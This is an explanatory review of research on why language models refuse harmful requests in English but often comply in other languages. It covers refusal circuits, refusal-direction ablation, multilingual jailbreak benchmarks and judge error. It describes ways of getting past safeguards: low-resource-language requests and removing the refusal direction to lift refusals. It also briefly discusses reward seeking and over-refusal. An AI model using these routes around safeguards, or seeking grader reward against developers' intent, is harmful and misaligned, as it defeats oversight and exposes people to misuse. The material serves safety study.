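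The example exaggerates in at least two ways. Real models process each token with several experts as well as attention, so no path is fully separate. Developers also commonly train with optimizers such as Adam, which divide each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. This partly offsets the fading gradient and can give rarely used experts relatively large updates.

### How a shared refusal mechanism would solve the problem

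Now suppose that experts A and B only detect harm. Each adds a harm signal to the residual stream, and a later part of the model that both paths use turns the signal into a refusal. If the two signals are equally strong, all 1,000 prompts train the same later part, and the refusal rate rises to 98% on both paths. This would happen even if every training prompt went through A, as long as B had learned to detect harm during pretraining.

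The refusal circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks somewhat like this, because features for different dangers feed into shared features. Researchers have also tested whether one refusal direction works across languages.

Even a shared mechanism depends on its input. In the toy model, training raised the log-odds of refusal by about 6.0 for a full-strength harm signal. If the increase is proportional to the strength of the signal, the model refuses a request in a new language 69% of the time when the request produces half the usual signal, and 27% of the time when it produces a fifth. The latter is close to the 21% for B when the experts shared nothing. A low refusal rate could therefore come from a weak harm signal or from experts that share nothing, and we can't tell which from behaviour alone.

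### From mismatched generalization to internal mechanisms

Researchers noticed the general pattern before they studied it in language models. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined agents that kept their capabilities in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. In an example that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals produced the same behaviour in training, so the reward did not favour the intended one.

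Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, applied a related idea to safety training and called it mismatched generalization. A model's capabilities reach further than its safety training, so it can follow kinds of requests that the safety training did not cover. As *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarizes the argument, capabilities come from extensive data and generalize well, while safety training uses limited data and tends to overfit to the patterns it contains. Wei and colleagues distinguished this from competing objectives, where being helpful conflicts with being safe. That conflict can make a model fail even on a request in plain English.

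Mismatched generalization describes a difference between how far a model's capabilities and its safety training generalize, but it doesn't identify the cause inside the network. In the toy example, both the model with separate experts and the model with a weak harm signal would show this difference.

Jain and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They compared several kinds of safety training on artificial text generated from a formal grammar, which let them control exactly what made an input unsafe. Safety training made small changes to the feed-forward weights that separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters. Inputs designed to get past the training had activations closer to the safe cluster, so the model processed them as if they were safe. This fits the idea that safety training creates a working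 mechanism that some inputs don't trigger. However, those inputs were deliberately disguised, and safety training may miss an undisguised question in Yoruba for a different reason.

Later work revised the account of what safety training adds. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for refusal circuits in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B after pretraining but before safety training. The models already refused 16% to 48% of one set of harmful requests. The search kept the weights fixed and learned which neurons to switch off. In each model, it found a circuit containing less than 1% of the parameters. With the other feed-forward neurons switched off, this circuit refused every request in the set.

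Switching off these circuits raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests:

| Pretrained model | Intact | Refusal circuit off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 88.1% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The search method partly accounts for this result, because it selected for refusal from the chosen neurons and compliance from the remaining ones. Still, the result held for requests outside the search data, which suggests that safety training often strengthens an existing refusal mechanism instead of creating a new one.

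Yu and colleagues also ran independent searches on the same version of Llama-3-8B during safety training. The resulting circuits shared only 26% of their components on average. So a model may have several overlapping sets of neurons that can each produce refusals, and training might strengthen some of them more than others. The low overlap may also reflect the search method, which can pick different neurons from one run to the next.

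Limited data may not be the only reason that safety generalizes less well than capability. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained students to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. For a simulated quadcopter, the average training error was 0.1 with both kinds of teacher. For a language-model agent that managed customer records, the training error was 1.38 with the safe teacher and 1.00 with the unsafe one, but runs varied enough that this difference may be noise. On new tasks, though, students imitated the safe teachers considerably less accurately than the unsafe ones. The right precaution can depend on details of a task in ways that the basic skill does not, so safety may still generalize less well even with equal amounts of training.

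*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It trained a model to do profitable work without exceeding its permission. On 24 new tasks, this training reduced violations even when the permission was worded differently. The training used one overall allowance, but the effect carried over to tasks with a separate limit for each account. When given broader permission, the model used it, so it had not simply become more timid. These changes to the tasks are much smaller than a change of language, but the results show that a model can learn more than the wording of its training examples.

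### Why varied training may favour general strategies

A developer cannot train on every kind of input, so it matters which behaviours spread beyond the examples. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in an answer, $T$ its average over the model's answers, and $\omega$ an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score of each answer stays fixed, then

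$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait becomes more common when answers that have it gain probability, whether or not the trait itself earned the reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the equation becomes

$$\Delta T = T(1-T)(\omega_1 - \omega_0)$$

with $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ for the average change among answers with and without it. If 10% of answers have the trait, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.18 and that of the others by 0.98, the trait rises to 11.8%. A trait that no answer has cannot increase at all in this way. This is the same limit that makes reward training slow on paths where a model almost never refuses.

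Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with hints, some of them wrong. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model as training progressed. In a simpler simulation, a trait that correlated with good answers spread even though the reward did not depend on it, while a trait with a negative correlation became rarer.

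Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (reward-based training). The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which the model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly.

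A simpler model in *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, helps to explain why. If the model seeks reward in a share $q$ of its attempts at a task, its average reward is

$$R = q\,r_{\text{seek}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{local}}$$

Here $r_{\text{seek}}$ is the model's average reward when it reasons about reward, and $r_{\text{local}}$ is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Suppose that reward-seeking works better at first and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. Each new environment then strengthens reward-seeking in all the others, but improves local skills only in that environment. With enough environments, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

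The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions, and the post warns against taking the details too seriously. A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic transfers across environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Similarly, safety training across many languages and formats might favour a general ability to recognize harm over separate habits for each format. It might instead favour working out what the grader rewards. A model that learned either would look safe in training, but one that seeks reward might behave differently when it predicts that no grader would object.

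The evidence that reward training produces this is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reward training and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in OLMo 3 and did not find it.

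### Four explanations and how to test them

There are four main explanations for why a model might refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in another language, in code or in a specialist setting. More than one can be true of the same model, but each leads to a testable prediction.

**Missing mechanism.** The parts that produce refusal are not connected to the path the input takes, as with expert B in the first toy example. The model may represent the request as harmful, but nothing on that path turns that representation into a refusal. If so, raising the internal harm signal to the strength it usually has in English should make little difference, while training the parts specific to that path should restore refusal.

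Under the **weak trigger** explanation, the refusal mechanism is shared, but the input does not register as harmful strongly enough to set it off. If so, the harm signal should be weaker than for the same request in English, and raising it to the English level should restore refusal without further training. As a control, researchers need to apply an equally large push to harmless requests. If the model refuses those too, the push may have forced it to refuse everything. Restoring refusal by adding activity directly to the refusal direction would not rule out the first explanation, a missing connection, because this could bypass that connection.

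**Comprehension failure** means the model does not understand the input well enough to judge whether it is harmful. If this is the cause, the model should also do badly on harmless questions of similar difficulty, and many of its "compliant" answers should be muddled or irrelevant. The refusal gap should largely disappear when researchers compare only requests whose meaning the model can explain correctly. Translating a request into English is a weaker test, because translation could also strengthen the harm signal or move the request onto a path with a working refusal mechanism.

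**Rerouting** concerns what training did to the router. When several experts process a token, the standard router has a gradient that depends on

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial s_{ti}} = g_{ti}\,\big(E_i(x_t) - y_t\big)$$

Raising an expert's score moves the layer's output towards what that expert produces. If one expert already promotes refusal, training can lower the loss by giving it more weight, without correcting the unsafe experts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an alignment shortcut. An unfamiliar input could still reach the unsafe experts.

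To test whether safety training rerouted inputs or corrected the experts themselves, researchers can keep the trained experts but restore the routing from before safety training. If rerouting produced the improvement, known harmful requests should start to succeed again, as Liang and colleagues report. If training corrected the experts, most of the improvement should remain. This kind of rerouting cannot explain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's high compliance rate in Yoruba, because that model is dense and has no router.

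## How much does safe behaviour differ between languages?

All four explanations assume that models are less safe outside English. That is often true, but the size of the gap varies greatly, and some models are safer outside English.

Researchers began reporting the gap in 2023. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the first studies. Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages, and Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages.

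XSafety, another early test set, also covers ten languages. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, took its published harmlessness scores for four models of that period and added each model's lowest score (higher is safer):

| Model | English | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
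| Llama-2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

All four models scored highest in English. ChatGPT had a higher average than PaLM-2, but its lowest score was below PaLM-2's lowest. Vicuna's Bengali score was far from its average. Llama-2 had no scores for Bengali or Arabic, so its lowest score may make it look safer than it is.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

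Zhang and colleagues put the MultiJail requests to 16 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each request in each language, about 1.9 million in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the answers. Clear refusals counted as safe, as did answers with only general information that nobody could act on. Anything more helpful counted as unsafe.

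The share of unsafe answers mixes several causes. A model may be weak in every language or only in one, and a request may be hard to handle anywhere or only in translation. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here each configuration is a student, each request is a question, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer from model $j$ to request $i$ in language $L$ is

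$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first inner bracket is the model's safety in that language, and the second is the difficulty of the request in that language. Here is one request worked through in English and in a second language:

| Term | Meaning | English | Second language |
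|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| $\theta_j$ | The model's general safety | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | This model's own gain or loss in the language | 0 | −0.26 |
| $\beta_i$ | The request's difficulty in English | 0 | 0 |
| $\gamma_L$ | The language's added difficulty for every model | 0 | 0.20 |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Added difficulty of this request in this language | 0 | 0.46 |

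The values of $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are averages from the study, and 0.46 is the median size of $\tau$. The other numbers are invented. In English, the three language terms are zero by definition, so

$$P = \sigma(2.72 \times 1.00) \approx 0.94$$

In the second language,

$$P = \sigma\big(2.72 \times [0.74 - 0.66]\big) = \sigma(0.22) \approx 0.55$$

Together, the three changes lower the chance of a safe answer from 94% to 55%, although each alone would have left it between 81% and 90%. If this request had been easier in the second language, with a $\tau$ of −0.46, the changes would have cancelled out and the chance would have stayed at 94%. A model's chance of answering safely in a given language can therefore vary greatly from one request to another.

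To tell $\gamma$ from $\tau$, the method needs some requests whose difficulty differs between languages only by $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests that seemed most stable and assumed $\tau$ was close to zero for them. They tested this way of choosing on simulated data in which they knew the right answer. When requests became harder about as often as they became easier, at most 4% of the chosen requests were wrong. With a mixture like that in the real data, between 3% and 27% were wrong, depending on how many requests had a gap. When half of all requests became harder and none became easier, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. The split between $\gamma$ and $\tau$ is therefore less certain than the raw rates of unsafe answers.

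### Some models are less safe in English

The share of unsafe answers varied more between model families than the early results would suggest, and 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest share in English:

| Family | Unsafe answers, all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
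| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

Changing the randomness setting rarely changed a model's overall behaviour much, so counting each model once is fairer. Counted this way, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English. GPT models followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok had by far the clearest reversal. Its models gave unsafe answers more often in English (22.0% of requests) than in Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). Most of the difference came from the versions that answered without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The rates for the reasoning versions were 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

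A model that can't understand Bengali might look safe because it never gives a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok family, using a smaller GPT model to pick out answers that showed the model hadn't understood the language. These made up 2.2% of the answers in the three low-resource languages, ranging from 0.7% in Bengali to 4.0% in Javanese. Removing them changed the share of unsafe answers by less than one point in each language. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers and typically found detailed help in English and a short refusal in the other language.

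The audit caught only obvious confusion, such as a reply that asked for a translation or was unrelated to the request. It counted any refusal as genuine, so a model that recognized one alarming word in a Swahili request and refused without understanding the rest would have passed. Comprehension failure in this strict sense is rare in Grok, but partial understanding could still explain some of the refusals.

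Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on part of XSafety and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal is therefore not limited to Grok, and which models show it seems to depend on the requests used.

Nobody has explained the reversal yet. Both test sets began as English text, so the English requests may be clearer and more natural than the translations. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because all the models received the same requests and only some showed the reversal. English may also dominate the training that makes models helpful, and in a model with weak refusals, that training could raise compliance most in English. This second explanation is a guess, but it would fit the conflict between helpfulness and safety that Wei and colleagues described.

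The opposite patterns partly cancel out when researchers pool the models, so language alone is a poor predictor of whether an answer will be safe. Zhang and colleagues compared predictions based on different kinds of information. They scored each by the chance that it ranked a random safe answer above a random unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.50. Predictions from the language alone scored 0.53, while those from the model alone scored 0.70. Predictions from the request and the language together scored 0.89, and the full item response model scored 0.94.

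The languages differed more consistently in how predictable the answers were. In the low-resource languages, a model was more likely to refuse the same request on some attempts and comply on others. A test that takes one answer per request will therefore be noisier in Javanese than in English.

In the ten-language study, every GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configuration gave unsafe answers to at most 6.6% of requests on average across the languages. None of them could therefore have a gap between any two of those languages as large as the 81 points that Wang and colleagues found between English and Yoruba in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ten languages did not include Yoruba.

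### Correlated refusals do not prove a shared mechanism

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could account for the differences between models. If one score per model is nearly enough, the first factor accounts for much more of the variation than the second. The dominance ratio is the first factor's share of the variation divided by the second's, and the researchers required a value above 3 before treating safety as a single scale.

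The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail, which is strong evidence for a single scale, and 3.31 on XSafety, which is borderline. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism rather than a separate circuit for each topic.

The data don't establish that conclusion. Suppose three models each have two unconnected refusal circuits, one for weapons and one for fraud. The first developer trains both circuits lightly, the second moderately and the third heavily, so the models refuse 70%, 85% and 98% of requests on both topics. One score per model would describe these results perfectly, yet switching off the weapons circuit would not affect refusals of fraud requests. Conversely, models with one shared refusal mechanism could have poorly correlated refusal rates on the two topics if some were better at recognizing weapons requests and others at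 recognizing fraud requests.

The sample weakens the inference further, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models and five developers, and a developer that works harder on safety probably does so for many topics at once. Factor analysis is still useful for deciding whether one safety score can summarize a model, but finding out whether the same internal parts produce the refusals requires an intervention such as ablation. Zhang and colleagues cite other work that found a single refusal direction inside models, but the correlations add little to that separate evidence.

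The factor analysis was also about kinds of harm, not languages. Even if weapons and fraud requests in English shared one refusal mechanism, the computation path for Swahili requests might not connect to it.

### Translation, culture and judges

Translation can make a harmful request harmless. MultiJail includes an English question about how to start a car without a key to steal it, but the Bengali version asks how to warm up a car. Only 43% of the answers to the Bengali version counted as safe, and its $\tau$ was 8.2, about 18 times the median size. Some of the answers counted as unsafe may have only explained how to warm up a car.

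Native speakers rated the translations for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Of 945 translated requests, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems, together about 11%. Six severe mistranslations appeared among the 50 most extreme values of $\tau$, compared with the two the researchers expected by chance.

Even so, translation quality as scored by automatic measures explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$ (a correlation of about −0.10). Those measures agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, which could hide a stronger relationship, but the speakers' ratings had an even weaker correlation with $\tau$, at −0.01. Most of the translations were good, so the bad ones could badly distort a few requests and still explain little of the overall variation.

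Cultural differences are harder to measure. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of $\tau$ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to American Social Security numbers. A model may associate such a term with harm less strongly in Bengali than in English, which would be a kind of weak trigger. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the study covered only 30 cases and did not examine the models' internals.

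The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the real risk from the same answer may also be small in one country and considerable in another, for example where few laws control access to biological materials. The brief also recommends measuring how much an answer adds to what the user could have done without it, which a compliance rate does not show.

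GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests in MultiJail as harmless or mostly harmless on their face. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer is scored as safe even though it has over-refused, while a more helpful model loses points. If a model is generally more cautious in one language, such requests will make it look safer in that language.

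Automated judges are another source of error, which may vary by language. Zhang and colleagues had two people score 300 answers, 30 in each language. One agreed with GPT-5.2 about whether the answer was safe in 93% of cases, and the other in 97%. Agreement was higher in English than in Bengali, Javanese or Chinese, though 30 answers per language is too few for a precise comparison. Human scoring doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scorers relied on Google Translate for most of the languages.

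When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the share of answers judged unsafe rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% for Grok's worst configuration. These shifts are small compared with Grok's 17-point gap between English and Bengali without reasoning, but they could hide a smaller gap between languages in a safer model.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a test with seven other countries and the European Union, using more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. Automated judges and human experts also disagreed substantially in several of these languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a judge is not necessarily reliable in a well-resourced language. In the same test, safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get around them, especially outside English.

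### Small models, current models and finished products

Safety can differ even between well-resourced European languages. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, compared the safety of small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families in English and Italian. Most did worse in Italian, and safety training in English alone did not reliably close the gap. *LLMs Lost in Translation* used 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and found that ten older models were often inconsistent across languages and kinds of harm. Llama 3.2, for instance, was notably unsafe in Italian on requests about tax crime, a failure that an average over all kinds of harm could easily hide.

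These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They may understand other languages less well, and their developers may have given them less safety training. We therefore can't learn how Italian and Swahili differ by comparing an Italian result from a small open model with a Swahili result from Claude. Isolating the effect of language requires giving the same model matched requests in each language.

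The study by Zhang and colleagues leaves the question open for the most capable models, because it covered only closed commercial models or services, most of them small or fast versions such as GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Safety also changes quickly from one generation to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists misuse significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless requests. This overall improvement doesn't show whether the gap between languages has narrowed or whether the gains went mainly to the languages in the training data.

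Developers often also protect deployed products with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, from these classifiers or from both, and recommends testing the model and the product separately. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks for Astra without such outside safeguards, so those benchmarks measure the model's own behaviour. In the Grok audit, the provider's interface blocked fewer than 1% of requests in each language, so this blocking can't explain the reversal.

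If a classifier trained mostly on English misses a harmful request in Telugu, the user may get an unsafe answer that the product would have blocked in English, even though the model itself behaves the same way in both languages. This matters for research on computation paths because changing the model's experts or neurons would not fix the classifier.

### Few tests cover more than twenty languages

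People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20. Tests of whether models help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with advanced cyberattacks are especially likely to be in English only.

Yong and colleagues documented a similar imbalance in research. They collected nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops of 2020 to 2024 and discarded the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety. Papers on English outnumbered those on Chinese, the next most studied language, by almost ten to one. Many smaller languages appeared only in studies of a dozen or more languages. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

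They describe the imbalance as growing, and in absolute terms it did, from 6 English-only papers and 1 other in 2020 to 118 and 35 in 2024. But the share of papers that included another language went from 1 in 7 to nearly 1 in 4, with no clear trend in between. Work on other languages roughly kept pace with the growth of the field.

A newer review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), still lists the availability of test data and biased evaluation among the main problems. Translating English tests is cheap and gives matched requests, but it introduces the errors described above and misses harms that have no English equivalent. *Mind the Language Gap* (2026) instead generated its prompts from topics on Italian Wikipedia. The four models it tested differed in how consistently they refused across sensitive subjects. Prompts based on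 local material fit the culture better, but they can't measure a gap between languages without English counterparts. Zhang and colleagues know of no test set that is written by native speakers, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous requests.

Most tests also use clean text in one language at a time. Yong and colleagues note that people mix languages within a sentence or write one language in another's script, and that models can behave less safely on such text. Good results in standard written Arabic may therefore be weak evidence of how safely a model responds to Arabic as people type it to their friends.

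Developers' reports often give less detail than the research papers. In 2025, Yong and colleagues reviewed 24 top-ranked models with technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described both safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. The Llama 3 report gave adversarial test results for eight languages, six of them well resourced, but other developers later adapted the model to other languages, such as Indonesian.

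Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a predecessor of Gemini 4, reports that the result of Google's automated multilingual safety test changed by about 0.1 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro, with multiple languages combined. A combined change that small could mean that no language changed, or that one improved clearly while another declined. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report results separately by language, dialect or script, and kind of harm, along with how often the judges disagreed.

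## Do languages share one refusal mechanism?

Researchers test whether two languages share a refusal mechanism by changing the model's activations while it processes a request, because similar refusal rates could come from different internal parts. If they remove a signal they found in English and the model also stops refusing in Thai, refusals in both languages depend on that signal. In most of these experiments, the signal is the refusal direction.

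### Finding and testing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) established the English result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each set. The difference between the two average activations, taken at every layer and at several token positions just after the instruction, gave many candidate directions. They then used a few dozen more instructions to select the direction that affected refusal most while changing other behaviour least.

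With $r$ for the direction and $h(x)$ for a request's activation, the request's score along the direction is

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The direction is the difference between them, (3, 4), which has length 5. The average harmful request scores (4×3 + 3×4)/5 = 4.8 and the average harmless one scores −0.2. A harmful request in another language might have the activation (2, 1) and score 2.0, which is between the two.

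A difference in averages is only correlational evidence, so Arditi and colleagues ran two causal tests. They first removed the part of every activation that lies along the direction, which sets all the scores to zero, and the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. They then added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, and the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

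So refusal in these models requires the direction, and adding enough of it causes refusal by itself. Adding it can make a model refuse almost anything, as in the yoga example. If a later experiment restores refusal in Yoruba this way, that doesn't show that the model had detected anything harmful in the request.

A single refusal direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of tasks that the model can't do or that the user underspecified. However, adding any of the directions had a similar effect, increasing both refusal and over-refusal. Using sparse autoencoders, the study also found a core of shared refusal features, along with others that mostly shape how the model words a particular kind of refusal.

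### The direction carries over between languages

Wang and colleagues extended these tests to 14 languages, using Google Translate to translate the English instructions. When they removed the English refusal direction while several models processed the harmful requests, compliance rose substantially in every language. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of the requests, removing the direction raised the rate to 87%.

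English might be a special case because it makes up so much of models' training data. Wang and colleagues therefore also extracted refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai, which belong to different language families and use different scripts. Removing any of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also carried over widely, but those from Yoruba mostly did not.

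In the reverse test, adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance to near zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception. In Gemma, adding the English direction cut Yoruba compliance by about half, to 28%.

The directions also point roughly the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that are parallel and 0 for two that are at right angles:

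$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Wang and colleagues found consistently high similarity between languages, at the layers that gave the most effective directions.

If the languages share a direction, why does compliance differ so much? Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

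$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the other group is twice as far away as the request's own group. A score near zero means that the groups overlap. Here are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct next to its compliance rates:

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
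| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

English does stand out, but separation predicts refusal poorly among the other languages. Harmful and harmless requests overlap more in German than in Yoruba, yet the model refuses nearly all harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues note that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the silhouette score even when the group is in the wrong place. A request's position along the refusal direction may therefore matter more than the overall distance between the groups.

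Another experiment supports this. The model's activations for harmful requests it complied with lay between those for harmful requests it refused and those for harmless requests. Wang and colleagues shifted the activations for the complied-with requests towards those for the refused ones, using the average difference between the two groups. Compliance with these requests fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% in the six languages they reported, which did not include Yoruba.

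### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so its poor transfer could have been a quirk. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added three languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic. The table shows compliance with harmful requests before and after removing the direction from each language:

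| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The raw rates are misleading for Bashkir and Tajik because compliance had little room to rise. Ivanova corrected for this by dividing each change by the largest possible increase:

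$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Removing the English direction raised Belarusian compliance from 0.24 to 0.99 in her rounded figures, so

$$\Delta = \frac{0.99 - 0.24}{1 - 0.24} = \frac{0.75}{0.76} \approx 0.99$$

The English direction therefore accounts for nearly all Belarusian refusals. In Bashkir, compliance rose by 9.8 of a possible 12.1 points, a normalized effect of 0.81. In Tajik, the normalized effect is 0.89. Qwen seldom refuses in these two languages, but when it does, the refusal depends on much the same direction as in English.

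Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik worked much less well. Ivanova concludes that they do not reliably affect refusal in any language. That is fair for Bashkir, whose direction had a normalized effect of 0.01 on English, but too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (a normalized effect of 0.30) and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (0.63). The Tajik direction evidently contains part of the shared signal.

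The measure also exaggerates small changes when compliance is already high. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered Bashkir compliance by 15.7 points, and dividing that by the 12.1 points available gives a normalized effect of −1.30. Compliance did fall, but the normalized effect is this large mostly because the denominator is small.

These directions might fail because there are too few refusals to learn from. Ivanova's procedure, adopted from Wang and colleagues, first discards harmful requests with a negative refusal score so that the average reflects refusal. Qwen complies with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, so few clear refusals may remain. The score also depends only on the first token of the reply, so some requests may pass the filter even though the model goes on to answer them.

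The contrast is also weak. Ivanova's silhouette scores were 0.36 for English and 0.17 for Belarusian, but only 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. When two groups overlap that much, random variation between requests can easily distort the difference between their averages.

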